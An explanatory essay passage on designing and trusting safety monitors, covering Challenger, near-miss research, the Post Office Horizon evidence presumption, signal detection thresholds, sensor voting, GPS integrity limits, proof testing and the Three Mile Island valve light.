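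AECL also failed to learn much from the earlier accidents. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers suspected a faulty switch but couldn't reproduce the fault. They changed the design and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a suspicious burn a few months later, AECL replied that the machine couldn't have caused it and that it knew of no similar injuries.

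### Damage that became normal

On 28 January 1986, six months after the sensor failures that Jenny Howard had dealt with, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into another flight, and all seven crew members died. Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was made of sections, with two rubber O-rings in each joint to contain the hot gas. A joint on the right-hand booster failed to seal.

Engineers first found an eroded O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The design didn't allow for any erosion. They investigated and found what seemed to be a limited cause, and the next few flights were mostly free of damage. When erosion returned, tests suggested that a ring could lose more material than it had lost in flight and still seal. The engineers concluded that the damage was within a safety margin and that the backup ring would hold if the main one failed. Each safe return seemed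 to confirm this, and they came to expect damage that they had once seen as a reason to investigate.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She described how engineers repeatedly noticed a sign of danger, officially acknowledged the increased risk, reviewed the evidence and accepted the risk, after which the shuttle flew. She argued that the people involved mostly followed NASA's rules and believed the joints were safe. Many other accounts blame managers for knowingly risking the crew's lives to keep to a schedule, and Vaughan agreed that the schedule mattered. If she is right, stricter enforcement of the rules wouldn't have been enough, because the group's idea of acceptable damage had changed.

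Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, wrote in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986) that erosion of the shuttle's O-rings "was not something from which safety can be inferred". He compared this to a beam in a new bridge that cracks a third of the way through. The crack shows that the beam is behaving in a way the designer didn't understand, so the engineer shouldn't conclude that it has a safety factor of three.

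The flight record was also too short to support much confidence. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle, so the 95% upper bound on the chance of disaster per flight was about 12%. Feynman reported that some NASA managers put the risk at one in 100,000.

The record also did not cover the conditions on the day of the launch. The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at about 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and the forecast implied about 29. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against it. They found it hard to prove that cold was the problem, partly because a flight at 75 degrees had also had damage. But the discussion concentrated on the damaged flights. When the commission later included the undamaged ones, it found damage on only four of the 21 launches at 61 degrees or above, but on all three of the colder ones.

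### Near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley tested whether people generally draw reassurance from a lucky escape. They asked participants, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of a fictional space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the manager nearly as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

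In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dangerous storm. Everyone received the same estimate of the chance that the storm would wreck the rover, but those who knew that it had survived earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. Dillon and Tinsley found that the earlier escapes made the same probability feel less dangerous. Surviving a storm is some evidence of low risk when the risk is unknown, but these participants already had an estimate.

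The effect depends on how people see the near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Hazardous Decision Making*, distinguished between disasters that people seem to have avoided and disasters that almost happened. If a hurricane leaves a house untouched, its owners may be less inclined to buy insurance for the next one, but they are more likely to protect themselves if they also learn how close it came to causing serious harm. An eroded O-ring could support either interpretation, so the person who writes the post-flight report has considerable influence over which one people adopt.

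### A legal presumption that computers work

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes a legal presumption in England and Wales that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until its repeal in 2000, a section of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly, as the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* explains. The Law Commission had recommended the repeal in 1997, partly because it accepted that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering wrong data, which implies that silent failures are uncommon.

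The Post Office, which had argued for the change, benefited from it when prosecuting the people who ran its branches. Its accounting system, Horizon, sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, the Post Office didn't have to prove that Horizon was reliable. A defendant could challenge the presumption of reliability, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled the records of Horizon's faults, and keeping those faults from the courts made the system appear more reliable.

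Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports more than 900 convictions based on the Horizon accounting system between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, roughly a sevenfold increase in the annual rate. The increase was a reason to check Horizon for faults, but it didn't prove there were any, because a better accounting system might also uncover more theft. Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

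The government invited evidence on the presumption in January 2025 but had not changed it when the House of Lords debated the subject on 10 March 2026. An amendment recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) would have abolished the presumption. Courts could still have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but would otherwise have had to be reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Supporters said that France, Germany and India already had stricter rules. The main practical objection, which the ministry had raised earlier, is that proving every device works could slow trials, because so much ordinary evidence now comes from computers.

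Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the convicted branch managers, expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases, but pointed out that this would leave the presumption in place. Elsewhere in the debate, published by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how people could challenge a computer's evidence without proper access to the system that produced it. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included possible rules on computer evidence, but their stated purpose was to encourage compliance with the existing conditions for admitting it.

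## How should a monitor trade false alarms against missed failures?

Whoever sets up a hospital heart rate alarm has to choose the rate at which it sounds. A higher limit interrupts nurses less often but misses more emergencies. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the mid-twentieth century, describes this choice mathematically.

### One threshold, two errors

Suppose a monitor reads the greenhouse thermometer at midnight to check whether the heater has stopped. The readings average 8 degrees when the heater is working and 4 when it has stopped. Draughts and the weather make the readings vary around each average in a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, so about two-thirds fall within 2 degrees of the average. The two curves overlap, and a reading of 6 is equally likely whether the heater is working or has stopped, so that reading gives no information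 about the heater.

The alarm sounds when the reading is below a threshold, which the designer has to choose.

| Alarm sounds below | False-alarm rate per night | Share of failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 degrees | 50% | 2.3% |
| 7 degrees | 31% | 6.7% |
| 6 degrees | 16% | 16% |
| 5 degrees | 6.7% | 31% |
| 4 degrees | 2.3% | 50% |

Engineers often plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The resulting curve, called the receiver operating characteristic, runs from a monitor that never sounds to one that always does. Changing the threshold only moves the monitor along its curve, so the rate of missed failures falls as the false-alarm rate rises, and vice versa. If the thermometer were useless, the curve would be a straight diagonal, because a threshold that caught 30% of failures would also sound on 30% of the other nights.

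A detection rate therefore means little without the matching false-alarm rate. If a manufacturer set the threshold at 8 degrees, it could truthfully advertise that this monitor catches nearly 98% of failures, but false alarms would wake the grower every other night.

To make both errors rarer, the designer has to move the two curves apart or make them narrower. The gap between their averages, measured in standard deviations, is called *d*′ ("d prime"), and here it is 2. Shielding the thermometer from draughts might halve the standard deviation, which would double *d*′ to 4. With the threshold at 6 degrees, both error rates would then fall from 16% to 2.3%.

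Averaging several readings has a similar effect if their errors are independent. Averaging *n* readings divides the standard deviation by √*n*, so averaging four would also raise *d*′ to 4. But a single draught would probably affect all four readings if they were taken a minute apart, and taking them half an hour apart would delay the alarm by an hour and a half.

Adding a different kind of measurement can reduce errors without the delay. Combining the thermometer with an equally informative instrument whose errors are independent raises *d*′ to about 2.8 and cuts both error rates to about 8%. A meter on the heater's power cable might do much better, since a heater that draws no current on a freezing night has almost certainly stopped.

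### What the two errors cost

Once the measurements are as good as they can reasonably be, the best threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let C_false be the cost of responding when nothing is wrong, and C_missed the extra harm from ignoring a real failure instead of responding to it. If the probability of a failure is *p*, responding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false and ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of *p* × C_missed. Responding is better when

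*p* × C_missed > (1 − *p*) × C_false

Adding *p* × C_false to both sides and dividing by C_false + C_missed gives

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If a missed failure is 1,000 times as bad as a needless response, people should respond whenever the probability of a failure is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. In the earlier worked example, about 9% of alarms were true. Ignoring one of those alarms would be as bad, on average, as 87 needless responses, while responding would be less bad than one. Ignoring it would make sense only if a missed failure were less than about ten times as bad as a needless response.

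The best decision can therefore be to act on the less likely possibility, as SLDS LMU's university lecture slides, *Advanced Machine Learning*, also note. The slides add that multiplying all the costs by the same number doesn't change the decision. The grower doesn't need to put a price on her orchids if she can say roughly how many wasted trips to the greenhouse she would make to save them.

The costs have to be consistent. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) explains how to avoid costs that make no economic sense. For example, it is a mistake to count the grower's lost sleep when an alarm is false but not when it is true, since she gets out of bed either way. A missed failure lets her sleep, so C_missed should be the damage to the plants minus the cost of getting up.

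The rule also requires a probability, but many monitors produce only a score. When a monitor learns from examples, designers sometimes try to account for how bad each kind of error is by changing the proportion of harmless cases in the training data. Elkan argues that this has little effect on some standard learning methods, and recommends training on the data as they are, estimating the probability of a failure, and then taking into account how bad each error is. People who use language models as monitors also have to work out what a given score means.

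For the greenhouse, we can calculate the probability directly. Given the two curves above, a reading of *x* degrees multiplies the odds that the heater has stopped by e^(6 − *x*), which is about 20 at 3 degrees and about 1/20 at 9 degrees. If the heater stops on one night in 1,000, the cost rule gives these thresholds.

| Cost of a missed failure, in needless responses | Respond below |
|---|---|
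| 100 | 3.7 degrees |
| 1,000 | 6.0 degrees |
| 10,000 | 8.3 degrees |

If the heater broke down ten times as often, the threshold would rise by almost exactly as much as if each breakdown did ten times the damage. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that, in general, the best decision depends only on the ratio of two products, each being the frequency of one kind of case multiplied by the loss from misjudging it.

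The middle row also shows a weakness of the rule, which assumes that the grower always gets up when the alarm sounds. Over 1,000 nights, a 6-degree threshold would wake her needlessly on about 159 and catch 0.84 failures on average. The assumed values make this worthwhile, since catching those failures counts as much as avoiding 840 needless responses. But few people would keep getting up after dozens of false alarms in a row. The experiments on compliance showed that false alarms can slow responses to later true ones, so C_false should include that damage as well as the lost sleep. Shielding the thermometer would work better than asking her to be more diligent, because it would cut the false alarms to 23 in 1,000 nights and catch more failures.

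False alarms and missed failures may also harm different people. A smoke alarm manufacturer may expect more blame for one missed fire than for a thousand false alarms, so it has a reason to choose a more sensitive threshold than its customers would. A factory manager who loses a bonus whenever production stops has a reason to choose a less sensitive one.

### When there are too few reviewers

The cost rule treats each alarm separately, as if somebody were always free to respond. Suppose the monitor in the worked example covers 10,000 sessions a day. It raises about 109 alarms, of which 9.5 are true, but the reviewers have time to check only 30. All 109 are worth checking under the cost rule, so it doesn't help the reviewers choose which 30 to check.

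If the monitor also reports how suspicious each session looks, reviewers can find many more failures by checking the most suspicious sessions first than by picking alarms at random. Suppose 20 of the alarms are strong, each with a 30% chance of being true, and the other 89 each have about a 4% chance. Thirty alarms picked at random would contain about 2.6 failures on average. Checking all 20 strong alarms and 10 of the weak ones would find about 6.4.

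The remaining 79 weak alarms go unchecked, although each has about a 4% chance of being a failure, 40 times the 0.1% threshold. The main limit is now the reviewers' time. Checking a session with a 1% chance of a failure would mean skipping one with a 4% chance, so the lowest probability worth acting on has risen from 0.1% to about 4%.

The order in which reviewers check alarms should depend on how long each check takes as well as how likely the alarm is to be true. Suppose one alarm has a 30% chance of being true and takes an hour to check, while others have a 10% chance and take ten minutes each. Checking six of the quicker alarms also takes an hour and finds 0.6 failures on average, compared with 0.3 for the slower one. If some failures would do more harm than others, reviewers should rank alarms by the harm they can expect to prevent per minute of work.

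Raising the monitor's threshold until it produces about 30 alarms a day is simpler than ranking them, but less efficient, because the number of alarms would vary and leave reviewers idle on some days and overwhelmed on others. Keeping the unreviewed alarms in a queue isn't a solution either. The queue would grow by 79 alarms a day and soon be weeks long, so many failures would do their damage before anybody looked.

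An organisation can also use the gap between the two thresholds to decide whether to hire more reviewers. Another reviewer who could check ten weak alarms a day would find about 0.4 failures. If a missed failure is 1,000 times as bad as a needless check, finding those failures is worth about 400 needless checks, and the reviewer would make only ten checks. An organisation that still refuses to hire anyone probably doesn't believe the 1,000-to-1 ratio.

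### Voting among sensors

A monitor can use several sensors for the same failure and sound the alarm when a set number of them detect it. Suppose there are two sensors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate and a 5% chance of missing a failure, and their errors are independent. If either sensor can trigger the alarm, the monitor misses a failure only when both sensors miss it, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But the false-alarm rate nearly doubles, because either sensor can cause a false alarm. Requiring both sensors to detect a failure makes false alarms rarer but nearly doubles the rate of missed failures.

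| Sensors needed for an alarm | False-alarm rate | Share of failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 5% |
| One out of two | 2% | 0.25% |
| Two out of two | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Sounding an alarm only when at least two of three sensors detect a failure produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed failures than relying on a single sensor. This doesn't contradict signal detection theory, because the extra sensors provide extra evidence. A third sensor also helps with repairs, because when a system has only two sensors and they disagree, an operator can tell that one is wrong but not which.

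The best arrangement still depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If one case in 1,000 is a failure and a missed failure is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, two out of three has the lowest expected harm of the four arrangements. If a missed failure were more than about 4,000 times as harmful, one out of two would be better. Two out of two makes sense when a false alarm is almost as harmful as a missed failure.

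Voting works much less well if the sensors share a cause of error. Three greenhouse thermometers on the same warm wall may all read too high on the same night. Suppose each sensor still misses 5% of failures and has a 1% false-alarm rate, but a tenth of each kind of error comes from something that affects every sensor at once.

| Sensors needed for an alarm | False-alarm rate, independent | False-alarm rate, some shared causes | Missed, independent | Missed, some shared causes |
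|---|---|---|---|---|
| One out of two | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.25% | 0.70% |
| Two out of two | 0.01% | 0.11% | 9.75% | 9.3% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.7% | 1.1% |

The errors that voting was meant to prevent increase most. Under two-out-of-two voting, false alarms become about eleven times as frequent, and under one-out-of-two voting, missed failures nearly triple. Adding more thermometers to the wall can't reduce missed failures below 0.5%, because they would all miss the same 0.5%. Testing each sensor separately wouldn't reveal the problem, since each one still has the error rates its manufacturer specified.

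### Matching the response to the evidence

People can respond to a suspicious computer session by logging it for later, asking somebody to review it, restricting what the program is allowed to do, or stopping it. The stronger responses prevent more harm if the failure is real but are more disruptive if it isn't.

In one example, a failure does 1,000 units of harm if nobody responds. Responding uses resources whether or not the failure is real.

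| Response | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Best when the probability of a failure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.001 | 1% | 0.01% to 0.2% |
| Review | 1 | 50% | 0.2% to 2.3% |
| Restrict | 10 | 90% | 2.3% to 40% |
| Stop | 50 | 100% | above 40% |

Each boundary is the probability of failure at which the extra harm the stronger response is expected to prevent equals the extra loss it causes. For example, stopping instead of restricting prevents another 100 units of harm if the failure is real, but causes another 40 units of loss whether or not it is, so stopping is better when the probability of failure is above 40%.

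If stopping the program were the only response, it would be worthwhile whenever an alarm had more than a 5% chance of being true. With milder responses available, people act on much weaker evidence, because a review takes little effort, and they stop the program less often, because a restriction prevents most of the harm. An alarm with a 9% chance of being true would lead to a restriction instead of a shutdown.

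A response that people can undo also does limited harm when the alarm is false. If a reviewer finds nothing wrong after ten minutes, the program has lost only ten minutes of network access. The reviewer may instead find enough evidence to justify stopping the program. The table leaves out this advantage, so it probably understates the value of reviewing and restricting.

Responses that use few resources can also be too slow. If a program could delete a company's records in five seconds, a ten-minute review would prevent almost none of the harm, and the designer might have to restrict the program automatically before any review. A log prevents no harm if nobody reads it. Even short reviews can take more time than the reviewers have when there are thousands a day.

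### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Stopping is safe for many machines but not all, though designers often treat it as the safe response. A lift can stop between floors without hurting anyone, but a ventilator that switches itself off may kill the patient, and a program stopped halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable.

In such cases, the monitor should also account for the danger of stopping. Suppose a rocket engine may be overheating, and an overheating engine has a 20% chance of exploding and destroying the vehicle. If shutting the engine down carries a 1% chance of losing the vehicle, shutdown is safer when the probability of overheating is above 5%. If another engine has already stopped and a second shutdown would carry a 30% chance of losing the vehicle, keeping the engine running is safer even if it is certainly overheating.

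These figures are invented, but Jenny Howard faced the same kind of change on STS-51-F once Challenger had lost an engine. An automatic rule with a fixed threshold can't adjust to such a change unless its designers anticipated it. They can vary the threshold with the phase of flight, require a second kind of measurement before an irreversible step, or let a person disable the shutdown. Each option has its own risk. For example, the person may disable a shutdown that was needed.

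Another approach is to give the system a safer option than stopping, such as continuing with its best estimates, as the Ariane 5 inquiry board suggested. This fallback needs its own tests, because the main system may run for years without using it.

### Separate limits in satellite navigation

Aviation regulators limit both false alarms and missed failures, which avoids having to put a number on how bad a crash would be. A GPS receiver calculates an aircraft's position from the signals of at least four satellites. If a satellite transmits faulty data, the position may be wrong without looking wrong, so a monitor has to warn the pilot. If regulators limited only missed failures, designers could meet the limit with a monitor that warned pilots constantly. *Continuity and Availability Evaluation in Horizontal ARAIM* (2021) points out that the interruptions would make the system "impractical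 or even unsafe".

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the official requirements in *Annex 10* to its founding convention. It limits *integrity* risk, the chance that the position is dangerously wrong and the pilot isn't warned in time. It also limits *continuity* risk, the chance that the service stops unexpectedly, whether from a false alert or another cause. These are the limits as of 2020 for three phases of flight.

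| | En route | Approach without vertical guidance | Category I precision approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error that requires an alert | 3.7 or 7.4 km horizontally | 556 m horizontally | 40 m horizontally or 10–35 m vertically |
| Time allowed for the alert | 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Highest chance of a dangerous error without a timely alert | 1 in 10 million per hour | 1 in 10 million per hour | 2 in 10 million per approach |
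| Highest chance of losing the service | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million per hour | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million per hour | 8 in a million per 15 seconds |

Alert limits are tight for a Category I approach because it brings the aircraft close to the ground in poor visibility. *Global Positioning System Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) Performance Standard* (2008), the US standard for a system that corrects and monitors GPS signals, counts an approach as 150 seconds, or ten 15-second periods. ICAO's limits allow about one approach in 12,500 to lose the service, but only one in 5 million to have a dangerous error without a timely warning. Interrupting an approach is usually much less serious than such an error, since the pilot can climb away and try again.

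We can estimate the detection rate that the integrity limit requires. A study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, reports that GPS has had about three signal faults a year, or roughly one per 100,000 hours for each satellite. A receiver using ten satellites would then encounter a fault about once in 10,000 hours. If every fault could cause a dangerous error, the monitor would have to detect 99.9% of them to keep undetected errors below one per 10 million hours. SatSleuth, a website that lists typical integrity requirements, gives the same detection rate.

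The continuity limit caps how often service may be lost, and false alerts count toward it. *ARAIM TSG Reference ADD*, which describes a newer monitoring method, reserves a fraction of the limit for them. The FAA study assumed half, which allows a 4-in-a-million chance of a false alert in any 15 seconds.

A receiver can meet its limits on both false alerts and missed errors because it can also report that it can't support the planned approach. Suppose the quantity it tests has a standard deviation of 4 metres when nothing is wrong. To keep false alerts to 4 in a million, the designer sets the threshold at about 4.6 standard deviations. To catch an error 99.9% of the time, the monitor needs the error to exceed that threshold by another 3.1 standard deviations, for a total of about 31 metres. If the pilot needs a warning at 35 metres, the approach can go ahead. If the standard deviation rises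 to 5 metres, the smallest error the monitor catches that reliably rises to about 38 metres, and the receiver has to report the approach as unavailable.

This is a simplified version of the real calculation. A receiver using WAAS combines error bounds broadcast by the system with its own estimates to calculate a *protection level*, which the true error should almost never exceed. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the receiver shows the pilot that the operation isn't available. Poor satellite signals therefore reduce how often pilots can use the service, while both limits stay fixed. The WAAS standard requires precision approaches down to 200 feet to be available 99% of the time in parts of the mainland United States, compared with 99.999% for en-route navigation.

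A receiver can lose one type of approach and still provide some guidance. According to the FAA's *WAAS PAN Report 95*, the most precise service requires a vertical protection level below 35 metres, and the next most precise requires one below 50 metres. If the signals are too poor for any vertical guidance, the receiver may still offer horizontal guidance, which has a much looser alert limit. A suitable receiver with at least six satellites in view can also identify a faulty satellite, exclude it and continue.

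A false alert does more harm when the pilot has fewer other ways to navigate. For RAIM, an older monitoring method in which a receiver checks the satellites' signals against each other, the FAA study gives a maximum false-alert probability of 0.002 per hour when GPS only supplements other navigation, and a limit 200 times stricter when GPS is the primary means. ICAO likewise requires higher continuity where traffic is dense and the airspace complex, presumably because losing guidance there could affect many aircraft at once.

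The response also depends on whether the monitor has found an error or has stopped working. The FAA's *TSO-C129a, Airborne Supplemental Navigation Equipment Using the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, a 1996 standard for receivers, required a warning flag for invalid navigation data during an approach. If the monitor, RAIM, became unavailable after the start of the final approach, the receiver could delay the flag until the loss had lasted more than five minutes. Most aircraft would have landed by then, so the rule allowed a short period without monitoring to avoid interrupting a landing that was probably going well.

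The permitted delay for an alert also depends on how quickly an error becomes dangerous. Early instrument landing systems could suddenly command an extreme turn, and pilots had to counter it until the signal shut down or they disengaged the autopilot. A WAAS receiver smooths its measurements over 100 seconds, so an error appears as a gradual drift. The WAAS standard therefore permits an alert time of 6.2 seconds.

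It is hard to confirm from experience that a navigation system meets such strict limits. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that dangerous errors occur in fewer than 2 in 10 million approaches would take 15 million approaches without one. The WAAS standard instead relies on analysis of the design, which puts the probability below 1 in 10 million. It also reports that the largest observed error was less than 12 metres, but that the actual continuity "is not tracked".

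Errors with a shared cause are a particular problem for RAIM, because comparing satellites with each other can't reveal an error they all share. The FAA study gives the example of wrong data about the Earth's orientation. If the ground controllers used it to calculate every satellite's orbit, the signals would be consistent with each other but give the wrong position relative to the runway.

The study describes two occasions when several satellites had errors at once. In March 1993, errors grew over two weeks to as much as 40 metres because software had failed to reconcile the time references of different groups of satellites. Civilian users were not much affected, but only because the US military was deliberately degrading their signals by a similar amount. In 2002, a wrong value in a database of atmospheric corrections caused errors of up to 16 metres for five days.

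One remedy is to calculate separate positions from GPS and from another country's satellites and compare them. This could detect wrong orientation data if the two systems obtain their data independently. But each group of satellites would have to provide an accurate position on its own, so the approach would be available less often. Another remedy is to compare each new navigation message with the previous one, which could catch a sudden change in the orientation data without a second group of satellites.

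## How can designers tell whether a silent monitor is working?

If a grower hasn't heard the greenhouse buzzer all winter, the heating may have worked, or it may have failed without the grower knowing. The buzzer may have been unable to detect the failure, for example because its sensor was stuck at 19 degrees. The cold may have been at the far end of the greenhouse, where there is no thermometer. The buzzer's battery may be flat, or the buzzer may have sounded every night while the grower slept too far away to hear it.

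The grower hears nothing in all five cases, but the remedies have little in common. For example, a better sensor won't help if the battery is flat or if nobody can hear the buzzer.

### How far silence lowers the probability of a failure

In the earlier worked example, 10 of 10,000 sessions contained a failure, and the monitor had a detection rate (*d*) of 95% and a false-alarm rate (*f*) of 1% per session. On average, this monitor misses 0.5 failures and stays silent in about 9,890 sessions. The probability of a failure in a silent session is therefore about 1 in 20,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 across all sessions. Silence multiplies the odds of a failure by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), which is about 1/20 here.

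If the monitor instead examines only 70% of the sessions, and failures are just as common in the rest, then on average three of the ten failures occur in sessions it never examines. Among the seven failures in sessions it does examine, it misses an average of 0.35. That leaves 3.35 failures in about 9,920 silent sessions, or about 1 in 3,000, so silence now lowers the probability of failure by a factor of only three. Perfecting the detector would hardly help, because the three failures in unexamined sessions would remain.

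The same monitors give these results for other starting probabilities.

| Probability of a failure beforehand | After silence, if the monitor examines everything | After silence, if it examines 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8% | 25% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.03% |

If the monitor records which sessions it examined, people can replace these averages with separate estimates for examined and unexamined sessions. An examined session without an alarm has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing a failure, while an unexamined one still has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The true risk for unexamined sessions may be higher, because designers often leave out new kinds of activity that nobody has written checks for yet.

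A long silence can also be evidence that the monitor has stopped working. The monitor in the example sounds in about 1.1% of sessions, mostly by mistake, so a working one has only about a 0.4% chance of staying silent for 500 sessions. If there was a 1% chance beforehand that it was broken, the chance after 500 silent sessions is about 70%. Silence doesn't provide this evidence when a monitor almost never gives false alarms, so someone has to check that monitor another way.

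### Devices that act only on demand

Many protective devices do nothing for years. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* gives the example of a storage tank whose control system regulates how fast it fills. A separate safety system, with its own level sensor, controller and shutdown valve, stops the flow if the control system lets the level get too high. The shutdown valve is normally open, so a valve that has jammed open looks like a working one until the tank starts to overfill.

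Engineers look for such faults with proof tests, in which they make the device act and see whether it works. Let λ be the rate at which the device develops dangerous faults that nothing else would reveal, and *T* the time between tests. If the device is working after a test, the probability that it has failed by a time *t* later is 1 − exp(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. The probability therefore climbs in almost a straight line from zero just after one test to λ*T* just before the next. Its average is

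(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ λ*t* d*t* = λ*T*/2

This is the average probability of failure on demand. Green and Bell (2017) explain the factor of one half more simply in *Proof Testing*. On average, a fault appears midway between tests, so it stays hidden for half the interval.

One of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples has a rate of two dangerous faults per million hours. With yearly tests (every 8,760 hours), the average probability of failure on demand is 0.0088, or about 1 in 114. With quarterly tests of the same equipment, it is 0.0022, or about 1 in 457. If the tank's control system would let it overfill once every ten years, the tank would overflow about once in 1,140 years with yearly tests and once in 4,570 years with quarterly ones. In an example from Green and Bell, testing every two years instead of every year doubles the probability from 0.007 to 0.014, which lowers a safety system from integrity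 level 2 to level 1.

Proof tests rarely find a fault. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that their device would pass about 56 yearly tests, on average, before it failed one. The calculated probability of failure is low only because the tests continue, so 30 tests in a row that find nothing don't show that testing is a waste of money. Engineers at a site with 25 such devices should find a fault about every two years, which gives them some evidence about whether their estimate of λ is right.

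The formula applies only when demands are rare compared with tests. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, gives the rule of thumb that the demand rate multiplied by *T* should be much less than one. Otherwise, a real emergency is likely to reveal the fault before a test does.

Testing more often can also reduce protection if the device is offline during each test and the plant keeps running. If a test takes two hours, it adds 2/*T* to the average probability of failure, with *T* in hours, and the total is lowest when tests are about 1,400 hours, or two months, apart. Monthly tests would leave the tank slightly less protected than quarterly ones.

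Repairs create the same problem on a larger scale. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a pair of devices, either of which can provide protection alone. With yearly tests, hidden faults give the pair an average failure probability of about 26 in a million. If a repair takes a month and operators disconnect both devices while the plant runs, repairs add 1,460 in a million. Keeping the working device connected cuts the added risk to 37 in a million. Operators know when a device is under repair, so they can stop the plant until it is back, which they can't do for a fault nobody has found.

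### What an imperfect proof test leaves behind

The formula assumes that a test reveals every dangerous fault. HSE gives an example, with illustrative fault rates, in which a test can miss some. Operators can fully test a plant's shutdown valve only when the plant itself shuts down, every four years. Between shutdowns, they can move the valve part of the way and back without interrupting production.

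| Fault in the valve | Rate per year | Revealed by a partial test? |
|---|---|---|
| Control solenoid fails to vent | 0.005 | Yes |
| Valve sticks open | 0.004 | Yes |
| Valve doesn't close fully | 0.001 | No |
| Other, unknown | 0.006 | No |

With only the four-yearly test, the average probability of failure is 0.016 × 4/2, or 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months reduces the contribution of the first two faults to 0.009 × 0.25/2, or about 0.001. The other two still contribute 0.007 × 4/2, or 0.014, so the total is about 0.015, less than half the original probability. HSE points out that even hourly partial tests couldn't bring the total below 0.014.

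Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, give the general formula. If *c* is the share of dangerous faults that the regular test can reveal, and *T*′ is the time between complete overhauls, the average probability of failure is approximately

*c*λ*T*/2 + (1 − *c*)λ*T*′/2

A fault that the regular test can't reveal stays hidden until an overhaul or a real demand, possibly for the whole life of the system. In an example from Green and Bell, a device is tested every year but not overhauled for ten years. Its average probability of failure over the ten years is nearly twice as high as with a perfect test if the yearly test reveals 90% of faults, and five and a half times as high if it reveals half of them.

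Tests miss faults mainly because they differ from real emergencies. If a pressure sensor is connected to the plant by a narrow pipe, it can pass a test in which a technician applies pressure directly to it, even if the pipe is blocked and the sensor could never respond to the plant. Watching a valve move doesn't show that it closes tightly. Green and Bell recommend simulating the abnormal condition at the input and observing the device at the other end. They also want technicians to record whether the system would have worked in a real emergency, because a system that passes only after being adjusted would have failed in one.

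A test can introduce a fault, for example if a technician forgets to reconnect a wire afterwards. If a test instrument turns out to be inaccurate, engineers have to recheck everything they tested with it since its last successful calibration.

### The light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures disturbed the cooling of a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the cooling system, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, as designed. When the pressure fell, the valve received a signal to close but stuck open, and the reactor began to lose its cooling water.

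According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, a light in the control room showed only that a valve had been sent the signal to close. Nothing connected the light to the valve's position. The operators relied on the light and believed the valve was shut, and the leak continued for more than two hours.

Emergency pumps had started automatically and were injecting 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had learned to keep the water in the pressurizer, a tank below the relief valve, at a specified level. They worried that the system was filling completely, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the reactor core was uncovered for long periods, and the commission estimated that the metal cladding on 90% of the fuel rods failed.

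The light was one of several causes of the damage. The commission concluded that the pumps would have protected the core despite the open valve if the operators hadn't cut them back. It also found that the operators had overlooked other signs of the leak, though the control room made these hard to use. More than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Several instruments went off their scales, and some important indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that recorded alarms fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed, so some alerts didn't reach anyone in time to be useful.

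The President's Commission also notes that the relief valve had stuck open a year earlier, and that the plant added the light after that incident. Someone had recognised that the operators needed to know whether the valve was shut, but the new light showed only whether the signal to close it had been sent. Once the signal had gone out, the light looked the same whether or not the valve had closed, so it gave operators no reason to change their estimate of the odds that the valve was stuck. The light was normally right because the valve normally closed when it received the signal, but even years of correct readings would have been no evidence that the light could reveal a stuck valve.

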